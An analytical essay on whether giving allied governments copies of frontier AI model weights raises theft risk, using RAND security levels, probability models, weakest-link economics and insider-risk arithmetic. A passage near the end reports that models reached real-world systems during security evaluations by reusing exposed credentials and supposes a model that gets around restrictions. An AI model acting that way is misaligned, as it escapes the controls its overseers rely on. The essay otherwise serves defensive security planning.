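# Whether Giving Several Governments Copies of Frontier AI Model Weights Multiplies the Risk of Theft

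## What model weights are and who holds them

The weights of an artificial intelligence model are the numbers set during its training. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT converts text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights, often over months and on many thousands of specialised chips, until the output is useful. The developer then saves the weights as files, and anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. Frontier models are the most capable models of their day. The leading ones belong to a few American companies, which keep the weights private.

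Under several proposals, allied governments would build, hold or share frontier AI models together. One objection is that each additional custodian (a company, government or joint body that holds weights and is responsible for guarding them) gives thieves another target. The strength of this objection depends on what the governments would receive and how well the current custodians guard their weights.

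### The files and their theft

Developers seldom publish the number of weights, or parameters, in their best models, but the size of the files is roughly known. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND that shaped most later discussion, put frontier models in the terabytes. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage assumed a deliberately low figure of one trillion parameters and also estimated a few terabytes, depending on how precisely the developer stores each number. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at two bytes each, or half a terabyte when compressed to half a byte each, as is common.

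Files of that size fit on a portable drive but are hard to move over a network unnoticed. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second and about six months at one megabit per second. Much of the engineering of weight security relies on this difference in transfer time. Brundage points out that almost everyone who uses a model, including most of the developer's own researchers, can do so without direct access to its weights. A developer can therefore allow a low-bandwidth connection for questions and answers while blocking the high-bandwidth connection a thief would need.

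Stealing weights means copying them, so the owner can keep using the original and selling access to it without noticing the theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced hacking groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts its researchers interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public. Discovering a theft would not help much, because the police can seize a drive but cannot know how many duplicates exist. Because all copies are identical, a leak of one ends the secrecy of all the others, however well their holders guard them.

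According to RAND, a thief needs only two other things to run stolen weights: the model's architecture and computing power. The architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together, is a far smaller secret, and a skilled engineer might infer it from the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The cost per word somewhat understates the difficulty, because the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory at once. A two-terabyte model fills eleven AI chips with 192 gigabytes each, not counting the memory needed for the computation itself. That requirement excludes most hobbyists but is little obstacle to a state. The thief doesn't need to own the chips, either. The American telecommunications agency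 NTIA notes that whoever has the weights can run them on local machines or on capacity bought from a cloud company, which leaves the developer less able to monitor misuse.

Someone who steals a model's weights does not get the training data, the surrounding software or the next version. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that weights do reveal some of the methods used to make them. But anyone who wants to use those methods to train a successor still needs data, engineers and many chips.

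### Four things a government may receive

"Sharing a model" can mean at least four arrangements, and they expose the weights to very different degrees.

Under remote access, a government uses the model over a network while the weights stay with the provider, who can monitor, limit or cut off the traffic. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a software flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including the then restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is that summarises a report by the company. Anthropic could not have done this if the contractors had copied the weights. Remote access does carry the risk of distillation, in which an outsider trains a rival model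 on the answers, but the result is an imitation, and the provider can make collecting the answers slow and expensive.

Sealed hosting puts the encrypted model on the recipient's premises, inside hardware meant to stop the recipient from reading the weights. The recipient can read them only if that protection fails. Split custody divides the weights, or the key that decrypts them, among several custodians, so that a set number of them must combine their shares to obtain the model. A single share is useless by itself, but any group of custodians that reaches the set number can obtain the model.

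The remaining arrangement is a usable copy, which its holder can run, alter or duplicate without anyone else's consent. The argument that adding custodians multiplies the risk of theft applies most directly to this arrangement, the only one that is plainly a "copy of the weights". Under sealed hosting or split custody, a thief who gets into the building must also defeat the hardware or steal from other custodians.

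### RAND's attackers and security levels

How hard a copy is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed about thirty experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways of getting at weights, from stolen passwords and bribery to armed break-ins. It also sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC). Each class has a matching security level (SL), which a system reaches when it is likely to stop attackers of that class.

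| Attacker class | Who it covers | Approximate means | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access | SL3 |
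| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, decades of prepared access | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, not countries. A leading cyber power can mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserves OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so the class of attack a custodian faces depends on how badly an attacker wants its weights.

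At SL3, a developer gathers the weights onto dedicated, centrally managed machines and reduces the number of people and programs that can access them. Staff use the model through software that makes copying hard, and access to the weights requires more than one person's approval. The developer also sets up two independent layers of defence against theft, watches for disloyal employees, and hires an elite outside team that knows the design to attempt a break-in.

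SL4 shifts the critical protections from software to hardware. Physical devices limit how fast data can leave the isolated store, and nobody may bring a phone near it. Where the technology allows, the developer uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the processor. The developer also vets its investors and gives its security team the authority to overrule colleagues who object to the inconvenience. RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5.

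At SL5, weights not in production use sit on a network with no outside connection. Nobody enters unsupervised, suppliers must be extremely reliable, and protection matches what the American government requires for its most closely held intelligence. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet meet this standard, and that a company would probably need help from the national security agencies to do so.

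A more detailed plan, the preliminary draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), aims to make SL5 attainable by 2028 or 2029. It would keep each store of weights and the machines that run them inside a single facility, and require anything too large for the bandwidth cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Other sites could join the wider network over encrypted links only if each met the full standard. A foreign government hosting part of such a system would therefore have to build to the same specification, including its requirements for shielding rooms and vetting staff. The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government involvement.

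The upper levels are less certain than a numbered scale suggests. RAND defines SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, and its experts disagreed widely. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted the number in the low tens, a limit that would be harder to keep if each of several governments brought its own operators. RAND attaches no failure rate to any level, so the scale alone cannot be used to estimate how much more likely a theft becomes when a second SL4 custodian joins the first.

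### What developers say they meet

Anthropic itself judges that no developer of frontier models can yet be relied on to keep out a determined state. The company has applied its ASL-3 protections since it released Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). These are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, they do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using previously unknown software flaws, and no competitor meets that higher standard either.

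On RAND's scale this seems to fall a little short of SL3, because RAND's third class includes insiders as highly placed as a senior member of the research team. Anthropic at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but in May 2025 it amended its policy to exclude sophisticated insiders generally. The comparison is rough because the two scales do not line up exactly. Some of Anthropic's listed controls resemble RAND's, including limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The public version of the report withholds caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well they work.

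Anthropic's stated goals go further than its current practice. Its 2026 policy names RAND's SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, reports that the company makes such goals conditional because it now holds that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. In the October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets a target of July 2027 for broadly hardening its internal systems, arguing that security is about "the strength of the weakest link". In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

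Anthropic is judging its rivals as an outsider and a competitor, but its assessment agrees with that of Brundage, who once worked at OpenAI. He wrote soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in 2025 that some companies admitted they could not yet stop sophisticated state attackers, and that others did not even aim to. The SL5 draft, which was informed by consultations with the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, supports the same view, since it still describes SL5 as something to prepare for. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the views of more than twenty leaders from industry, government and civil society, concludes that no company can address the threat from states on its own.

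### Where the copies are now

To serve millions of users, the developer of a commercial frontier model loads the same weights onto machines at many sites, and other companies own much of this hardware. Anthropic, for example, relies on Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. Some sites are abroad, because customers want fast replies and often want their data to stay in their own region. Amazon's cloud has offered Claude from Frankfurt and Tokyo. Anthropic is now also building its own data centres, and for that reason it added physical security to its list of goals in October.

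The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that the security of a company's weights is at most as good as that of its computing providers. Cloud companies design their systems to shut out their own staff, and Amazon says that its servers give no employee, however senior, a way to access customers' data. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks, so this protection is weaker against someone who can open the machine. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services routinely operate against organisations on their own soil.

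RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among its 38 routes to theft, and the companies already face that risk. Anthropic expects it to grow, according to ai.rud.is, as new computing capacity comes into use at providers whose security is uneven. The risk from one more custodian should be compared with this arrangement, in which several organisations already have access to the machines. A new data centre that runs under the developer's own keys, rules and monitoring adds a building and its staff to what must be secured. A government with a usable copy also adds its own administrators, contractors and networks, and it can make further copies that the developer may never hear of. A government that hosts a sealed system falls somewhere between, and if the seal is good, it may add little more risk than a new cloud region does.

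Remote access would avoid most of this, but it leaves an allied government dependent on a foreign company and on that company's own government. The provider decides who gets what. Anthropic, for example, has kept Claude Mythos 5 to invited users, while the general public gets the same weights behind stricter safeguards. The provider also sees the questions, and Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, which would be awkward for a defence ministry or an intelligence service. NTIA notes that a user with the weights on its own machines need not share data with the developer. Thiergart and colleagues expect developers approaching fully automated AI research to get more of a model's value from using it internally than from selling access. In that case, the best models would be closed to customers, and an ally that relied on the public service would have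 to use weaker ones. Sealed hosting might keep an ally's data confidential, but without a usable copy of the weights, or at least a share in the decision to switch the model off, the ally would find it harder to protect itself against being cut off.

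## Why each additional custodian should add risk

A usable copy would free an ally from depending on its provider, but it would also give thieves another place to steal from. The argument against handing out such copies has four premises:

1. Each participating government receives a usable copy of the weights.
2. One theft, from any custodian, is enough to do the damage.
3. Each custodian adds a chance of theft that the others' chances do not already include.
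4. Sharing does not make the custodians safer by enough to compensate.

If all four hold, the total risk of theft rises with every custodian, and it rises most when the newcomer is the weakest.

Whether governments receive usable copies is a matter of design, since remote access, sealed hosting and split custody all avoid handing one over.

Because all the copies are identical, a single theft ends the custodians' control over who has the model. Gekker and colleagues point out that a thief could strip out the safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, compares stolen weights to openly published ones, except that the thieves would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a developer. The first theft may not do all the possible harm, though, because a state that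 stole a model would have reasons to keep it to itself, and a second theft by a criminal group would then make matters worse.

A new custodian adds risk only if thieves could succeed there when they would otherwise have failed. There is always some chance of a successful theft. Many secret and top secret networks run automated tests to check that they are cut off from the internet, yet one expert told RAND that unintended connections still occurred about 300 times a year. Whether this chance adds to the existing risk depends on how far the government's copy relies on the same machines, keys and staff as the developer's.

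Supporters of pooling mainly dispute the last premise. Allies might train one another's staff, pay for better buildings or share intelligence about attacks. How much this help would have to achieve can be calculated.

### Advice to keep copies few

Advice on protecting weights inside a single company already favours keeping few copies. At SL2, the second-lowest of its security levels, RAND advises developers to gather all copies onto a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring, because many other protections depend on this. SL3 focuses mainly on shrinking the attack surface, meaning all the systems, places and people through which an attacker could reach the weights. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that "the attack surface is the vulnerability" when an attacker is persistent.

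RAND's list of routes to theft includes less secure extra copies. These are mostly leftovers or kept for convenience, such as backups, checkpoints saved during training, or a file that a researcher meant to delete. RAND's examples come from outside AI. A thief stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept personal data about 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel. Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure environment, where attackers found them. A Heathrow Airport worker dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street that held details of security patrols and of the plans for protecting the Queen.

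These cases only partly support the argument. Often the security team had forgotten such a copy or never knew of it, whereas a government that received a frontier model by treaty would know it had one. The loss of control would still apply, because a developer cannot centralise or monitor a copy on another state's network.

The reasoning for limiting copies also applies to limiting the number of people with access. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends giving access to the weights only to those who need it, for as long as they need it. It adds that this is hard for a developer because training takes many teams, so many people end up with access. A government that only ran a finished model might need to give far fewer people access, so the developer is not necessarily the safest custodian in an alliance.

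Research on verifying international AI agreements gives another reason to limit how many places hold a model's weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) asked how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. To monitor how a model is used, inspectors have to account for every running copy, so Scher and Thiergart see promise in closely monitoring data centres that are secure enough to keep weights from leaving. They also note that if AI chips are concentrated in fewer countries, fewer governments have to cooperate. Their main concern is verification, but inspectors would also be unlikely to notice the theft of a copy they could not find.

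Gekker and colleagues propose devices that hold the weights in protective hardware, though they do not regard this as a complete solution. The devices would shrink the attack surface around each copy without necessarily reducing the number of copies.

### Combining the chances

Let p₁ be the chance that someone steals the weights from the first custodian within a year, p₂ the chance for the second, and so on. The first custodian keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p₁. If the custodians' failures are independent, so that a theft from one makes a theft from another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n of them keep their copies safe is the product of their separate chances of doing so. The chance of at least one theft is the remainder:

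P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Real failures are probably somewhat linked, which would change the totals, but the independent case is the simplest place to start. The individual chances in this table are illustrative, and the last column assumes they stay the same from year to year.

| Custodians and their yearly chances of theft | Simple sum | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in three years |
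|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2% | 2% | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Five at 2% | 10% | 9.6% | 26.1% |
| Four at 2%, one at 15% | 23% | 21.6% | 51.8% |
| Four at 2%, one at 5% | 13% | 12.4% | 32.7% |
| Four at 2% | 8% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| Five at 0.4% | 2% | 2.0% | 5.8% |

Going from one custodian to five equally secure ones raises the yearly risk of theft from 2% to 9.6%. If one of the five has a 15% yearly risk, the total rises to 21.6%, and the chance of a theft over three years is about 52%. Reducing that custodian's risk to 5% lowers the yearly total to 12.4%, while excluding it lowers the total to 7.8%. In this example, helping the weak custodian improve gives two thirds of the risk reduction that excluding it would.

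Under the formula, adding a custodian raises P by the newcomer's own chance of theft multiplied by the chance that none of the others suffers a theft. If four custodians each have a 2% chance of theft, there is a 92.2% chance that none of them suffers one. Adding a fifth with a 15% chance of theft then raises P by 13.8 percentage points, while adding a fifth with a 2% chance raises it by 1.8.

Sharing the weights multiplies the risk of theft by roughly the number of custodians only when each custodian's risk is small. Two thefts in the same year are then so unlikely that the total risk is almost the sum of the individual risks, so five equal custodians carry nearly five times the risk of one. If each custodian had a 60% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of five would lose them would be 99%, and on average three would. Someone who thinks that a particular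 state is almost certain to steal the weights from their developer therefore has little reason to worry that extra custodians will help that state. The objection to sharing is strongest for those who believe that present security is fairly good, or could soon become so.

By the same formula, five custodians with an equal risk q would keep the total risk at 2% only if (1 − q)⁵ = 0.98, which makes q about 0.4%. When risks are small, each of n custodians can have only about 1/n of the original risk. The developer is one of the five, so its own risk would also have to fall to about a fifth of what it was. If the allies' help only halved the developer's risk, to 1%, each of the four governments could have a risk of at most about 0.25%.

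The condition is easier to meet when the developer is badly protected. Suppose the developer's risk of theft starts at 10% and falls to 2% when it joins an alliance, and each of four governments also has a 2% risk. The total risk is then 9.6%, slightly lower than before, although five custodians hold the weights instead of one. The argument against sharing therefore requires evidence that help from allies would reduce the developer's risk by less than this, as well as a count of custodians.

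### When copies already exist

Frontier models already run at many sites, so it is unrealistic to assume a starting point of one well-guarded copy. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for disguising the layout of weights in a chip's memory, notes that the weights at these sites stay unchanged through millions of requests, which gives attackers time as well as a choice of targets.

Suppose a developer's model runs at twenty sites, each with an independent 0.5% chance of theft a year. The chance of at least one theft a year is then 9.5%. Adding another such site would raise that only to 10.0%, while adding a government custodian with a 15% chance of theft instead would raise it to 23.1%.

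With so many copies in use, one more hardly matters if it is as well guarded as the others. A less well guarded copy adds almost as many percentage points of risk as it would if only one other copy existed, even though the proportional increase is smaller. Adding a custodian with a 15% risk to a single custodian at 2% raises the total risk more than eightfold, to 16.7%. Adding the same custodian to the twenty sites multiplies the risk by less than two and a half. The increases are 14.7 and 13.6 percentage points, respectively.

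The figure for the twenty sites is probably too high even if each site's 0.5% is right, because sites that share keys, software and staff do not fail independently. A government's separately run facility would share less with them, so more of its risk would add to the total.

### Adding up and the weakest link

The saying that an alliance is only as secure as its weakest member conflates two claims. One, which the formula expresses, is that every custodian adds to the total risk, with a weak custodian adding the most. The other is that the total risk equals the weakest custodian's risk. For four custodians with a 2% risk of theft each and one with a 15% risk, the formula gives a total of 21.6% and the weakest-link rule gives 15%. The difference matters more when the alliance considers new members. A second custodian at 15% would raise the total to 33.4% by the formula but would add nothing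 under the weakest-link rule.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared shared goods whose amount depends on the sum of everyone's contributions, on the largest contribution, or on the smallest, which is the weakest-link rule. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this distinction to computer systems and illustrated the weakest-link case with a city wall of uneven height, where the defence depends on the lowest point.

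Suppose that member i gains vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. If R(x) is the chance that the system holds when the lowest effort is x, the member's expected payoff is

vᵢ R(min(x₁, …, xₙ)) − cᵢxᵢ

Each member has a preferred level of effort, at which a little more would cost as much as it gained: vᵢR′(x) = cᵢ. No member goes above the lowest effort among the others, because doing so would not raise the minimum. When the members act separately, the best they can reach is the lowest of their preferred levels, which belongs to the member with the least to gain for each unit of cost. In an alliance, this might be a government with no AI industry of its own to protect, or one that finds it expensive to vet staff and shield rooms. Worse outcomes can also persist, as Hirshleifer had found, because if every member expects the others to be careless, none gains by being careful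 alone.

Group size affects reliability in Varian's model, but for a different reason than in the formula. If members value reliability equally but have different costs, a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs, which lowers reliability. If the members are identical, group size has no effect, whereas the formula gives five identical custodians almost five times the risk of one.

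The two results differ because Varian's wall surrounds one city, while usable copies are more like identical documents in five safes in five buildings. A burglar with time for only one attempt would choose the worst safe, and the weakest-link rule would give the right total risk. With several burglars, or one who can keep trying, each safe adds to the chance of theft. Since leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred serious operations a year, adding the risks seems closer to the situation of governments with usable copies.

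Cornes (2007) studied "weaker-link" cases, which lie between these extremes: every contribution counts, but the low ones count for more. The formula has this property. With four custodians at 2% and one at 15%, cutting the weak custodian's risk by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.92 points, compared with 0.80 for the same cut at a strong custodian. That difference is small, and the weak custodian matters most because it has 15 points to remove where the others have two each, and its first few are probably the cheapest to remove.

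The weakest-link model also offers some support for sharing. When one member's extra effort cannot make up for another's neglect, nobody can leave the work to others. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed that people shirk least under the weakest-link rule and most when only the largest contribution counts. However, its participants moved in sequence, which probably reduced shirking. Varian shows that when members can see what earlier ones have done, the careless outcomes disappear and only the best of the stable ones remains. Allied governments would therefore need to see how well the others guarded their copies, which security agencies are reluctant to show anyone.

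Even that outcome falls short of what the members would choose together. If they all value security equally but their costs differ, the best level for the group depends on the average cost, while the level they reach separately depends on the highest. Varian proposes an agreed standard of care, under which a member that did less than the standard must pay the others' losses if the system fails. A court could enforce this among companies, but it is much less clear who would make a government pay for a stolen frontier model, or how anyone would calculate the sum.

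### Why nobody has measured the chances

Past thefts give little basis for replacing the invented percentages with real ones, because few custodians have held frontier weights, and only for a few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model. Suppose that five developers had each guarded frontier weights for four years without a theft. By the usual 95% standard, that record would be compatible with any yearly chance of theft from each developer up to about 14%. The calculation also assumes that victims discover and report thefts, which the experts RAND interviewed gave good reason to doubt.

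Those experts also scored the feasibility of each kind of attack from 1 to 5, but these scores cannot be converted into yearly probabilities of theft. Each score reflects whether a single operation could carry out one type of attack, usually against an average technology company with basic security. Stealing weights may take several such attacks against a developer with better defences. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks, and RAND calls the result a rough centre of opinion. The experts agreed least about the most capable attackers, who matter most when the target is a government's copy.

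The yearly chance of theft also depends on the number of attempts. An attacker with a 1% chance of success each time has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. Attackers choose how often to try and how much to spend, so p is not a fixed property of a custodian. In Varian's treatment of adversaries, failure depends on the difference between the defender's effort and the attacker's. A ministry that had kept its secrets for decades could become much more likely to be robbed once it received a frontier model, even if its procedures stayed the same, because attackers would try harder.

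RAND's security levels do not fill the gap, since they carry no failure rates. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither fully met that level. Anthropic disputed how the assessments were described, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Outsiders would probably find governments even harder to grade.

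The break-even condition requires less evidence because it depends on relative risks rather than absolute ones. For small risks, five custodians are no worse than one if each is about a fifth as likely to lose the weights as the developer would be alone. Allies could look for evidence by having the same expert team, of the kind RAND asks for at SL3, try to break into each custodian's systems with the same time, money and inside knowledge. This would reveal large differences between custodians, but it would not cover methods that only a hostile state has.

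## When custodians' failures are linked, and how an attacker chooses

With five custodians that each have a 2% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 9.6% only if their failures are unrelated. Custodians would buy AI chips from the same few makers, run much of the same software and perhaps rent space from the same cloud companies. A flaw in any of these shared products or services could expose all the custodians at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Attackers also link the custodians' risks by choosing whom to attack and how often.

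### Shared equipment

Suppose that each custodian's yearly risk is p, and that a share s of it comes from causes that strike every custodian together, while the rest comes from causes of its own. The chance of at least one theft among n custodians is then

P = 1 − (1 − sp)(1 − (1 − s)p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the results for five custodians are:

| Share of the risk that has a common cause | At least one theft in a year | Added by a sixth custodian | Average number exposed when at least one is |
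|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 1.8 points | 1.04 |
| Half | 5.9% | 0.9 points | 1.7 |
| All | 2.0% | 0 points | 5 |

When custodians use the same equipment, each new copy adds less risk of theft, but one flaw can expose every custodian. This trade-off is worthwhile if the copies are identical and usable, because the theft of one already ends the secrecy of the rest. An alliance whose members all hold such copies therefore has a reason to give every member the same well-tested equipment.

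Under split custody, by contrast, linked failures make theft more likely. If a thief needs shares from three of five custodians, each with a 2% yearly risk, and their failures are unrelated, the chance of success is about 1 in 13,000 a year. If half of each custodian's risk comes from a common cause, the chance is about 1 in 100. Members would therefore want to use different chips, software and suppliers from one another.

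Custodians with common equipment may not share a flaw for long, because some may install repairs sooner than others. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most AI servers use, repaired more than a thousand flaws in one month. Suppose an AI developer installs a repair within a day and a ministry takes 30 days. For the last 29 days, only the ministry has the flaw, and the published repair shows attackers where to look. Common equipment therefore reduces the added risk only if the custodians also maintain it at a similar pace.

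The model is the one component that all the custodians certainly share. Gekker and colleagues list the study of AI systems that attack the infrastructure they run on among their most cost-effective priorities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. If the shared model tended to get around restrictions in this way, every custodian would face the same risk, and trouble would probably start where the restrictions were loosest.

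Nobody has measured how much of the risk to weights comes from causes that custodians share. Software flaws are the most likely to be shared, while bribery, poor vetting and burglary mostly depend on the particular custodian.

### How many targets an attacker can afford

The calculations above use a yearly chance of theft, which already assumes some number of attempts. To show how the attacker's choices matter, this table instead uses the chance that a single operation succeeds, which is 2% against a strong custodian and 15% against a weak one.

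| What the attacker does | One strong custodian | Five strong | Four strong, one weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, against the weakest | 2.0% | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| One operation, against a custodian picked at random | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| One operation against each | 2.0% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| One operation against each, learning from failures | 2.0% | 18.5% | 29.8% |
| Five operations, all against the weakest | 9.6% | 9.6% | 55.6% |

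When an attacker can mount only one operation and knows which custodian is weakest, the weakest-link rule holds and the number of custodians does not affect the risk of theft. A leading state planning one of its rare top-priority operations is roughly in this position.

If the attacker has to guess who is weakest, the risk in the mixed group falls from 15% to 4.6%. Alliance members need to see how well the others guard their copies to enforce a common standard, but an inspection report that ranks them would greatly help a thief choose a target.

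If an attacker tries every custodian, the risk of theft depends on both the number of custodians and how weak the weakest one is. A leading cyber power could easily try all five.

The number of custodians matters more if the attacker learns from failed attempts. In the table, each failed attempt is assumed to raise the attacker's chance at the next custodian by one percentage point, and the attacker is assumed to try the weak custodian last. Five strong custodians then carry a risk of 18.5%, nearly twice the figure without learning. The risk is worse if custodians use the same equipment, because what the attacker discovers at one site applies at the next. Defenders can also learn if the custodian that stops an attack warns the others in time for them to close the same route. The leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports as their second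 most important priority.

An attacker with five operations could also aim all of them at one custodian. If repeated attempts are independent, five operations against a single strong custodian succeed 9.6% of the time, the same as one operation against each of five. Extra custodians therefore add risk only if a new target is worth more to the attacker than another try at the old one. It often will be, since a failed attack may alert the defenders, and some custodians have no opening that the attacker can use. But multiplying a fixed yearly risk by the number of custodians assumes that attackers will put as much effort into each new custodian as into the first, without reducing their effort against the others.

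An operation is worth mounting if its chance of success multiplied by the value of the weights exceeds its cost. Suppose the weights are worth $200 million to an attacker, about the reported cost of training Gemini Ultra, and an operation costs $10 million, the upper end of RAND's budget for a standard state operation. The attacker would then need a chance of success above 5%. If four strong custodians fell below that threshold and a weak fifth offered a 15% chance, the attacker would target only the fifth. Admitting that government would therefore raise the alliance's risk from this attacker from zero to 15%. A state that wanted the model for military reasons would probably value it at far more than its training cost, and would then find the strong custodians worth attacking too.

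### Breaches that spread

Intruders who get into one custodian's network may find a way from there into another's. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies situations in which each party's safety depends on the others' precautions. In its main example, an airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. The bag carrying the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and passed through Frankfurt and Heathrow without being inspected at either airport.

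In their model, an airline that does not screen has a chance p of suffering a loss L from one of its own bags. If the other airline does not screen, a transferred bag adds a further chance q of that loss. An airline's own screening removes only the first danger. Screening is therefore worth up to pL if the other airline screens, but only pL(1 − q) if it does not, because a transferred bag may destroy the plane anyway. With p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000, those limits are 200 and 180. If screening costs 185, both airlines will screen if each expects the other to, and neither will if each expects the other not to.

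Computer networks are worse, since an intruder who enters through one machine can often compromise all the rest. If nobody else in a network of n machines takes precautions, the limit for the remaining member falls to pL(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With the same numbers, the limit is 131 for five machines, and it approaches zero as the network grows.

Kunreuther and Heal's model applies to identical weights even if the custodians' networks never connect, because all of them lose control of the weights if any one copy is stolen. The model assumes that one failure does as much damage as several and that precautions entirely remove a member's own risk. Under those assumptions, a custodian's precautions are worth 92% of what they would be worth if it were the only custodian when each of the four others has a 2% risk, and only 52% when each has a 15% risk. One careless ally would not discourage the rest much,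 but several might. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extended the analysis to members who differ from one another and to disasters that can happen only once, a closer match to the first theft of a model.

Connections between custodians create risks beyond those of holding identical copies. If a thief has already stolen the weights from a ministry, a path from there to the developer adds little risk for that model, but it could expose training data or a newer model that the ministry never received. Such a path also adds risk when the ally holds no usable copy. Suppose intruders have a 10% yearly chance of entering a government's office network, and one in ten of those intrusions leads to the developer's weights. A developer whose own yearly risk was 2% would then face about 3%, even though the government had only remote access.

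One remedy Kunreuther and Heal discuss is an airline association whose members refuse bags from any airline that does not screen them. A developer could likewise refuse to connect its systems to a government that failed an inspection, or stop sending it new models. Cutting off an ally would be harder than refusing another airline's bags, particularly if the ally had helped pay for the model.

### People with access

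The risk of insider theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights, not necessarily with the number of governments. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. If a developer gives 500 people access, the annual risk is 4.9%. It rises to 5.6% if four governments each add 20 operators, and to 12.2% if each adds 200. Replacing the developer's 500 people with 50 at a joint facility would lower the risk to 0.5%, regardless of how many governments sent them.

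Much therefore depends on what the governments want to do with the model. RAND observes that many more people need to know a model's architecture than need access to its weights, including researchers who look for improvements and engineers who make it run faster. A government that set up its own development team, instead of only running a finished model, would spread knowledge of the architecture even if it gave very few people access to the weights.

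Rules that require two people to approve access work best when the two are unlikely to conspire. Two employees of the same ministry have the same superiors, who could order both of them to make an extra copy. Two people from different governments are harder to recruit or command together, so a joint facility could have better protection against insiders than any of its members could arrange alone. It would still depend on every member's vetting. The wartime atomic bomb project relied on Britain's vetting when it admitted Klaus Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy.

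### Thefts that nobody notices

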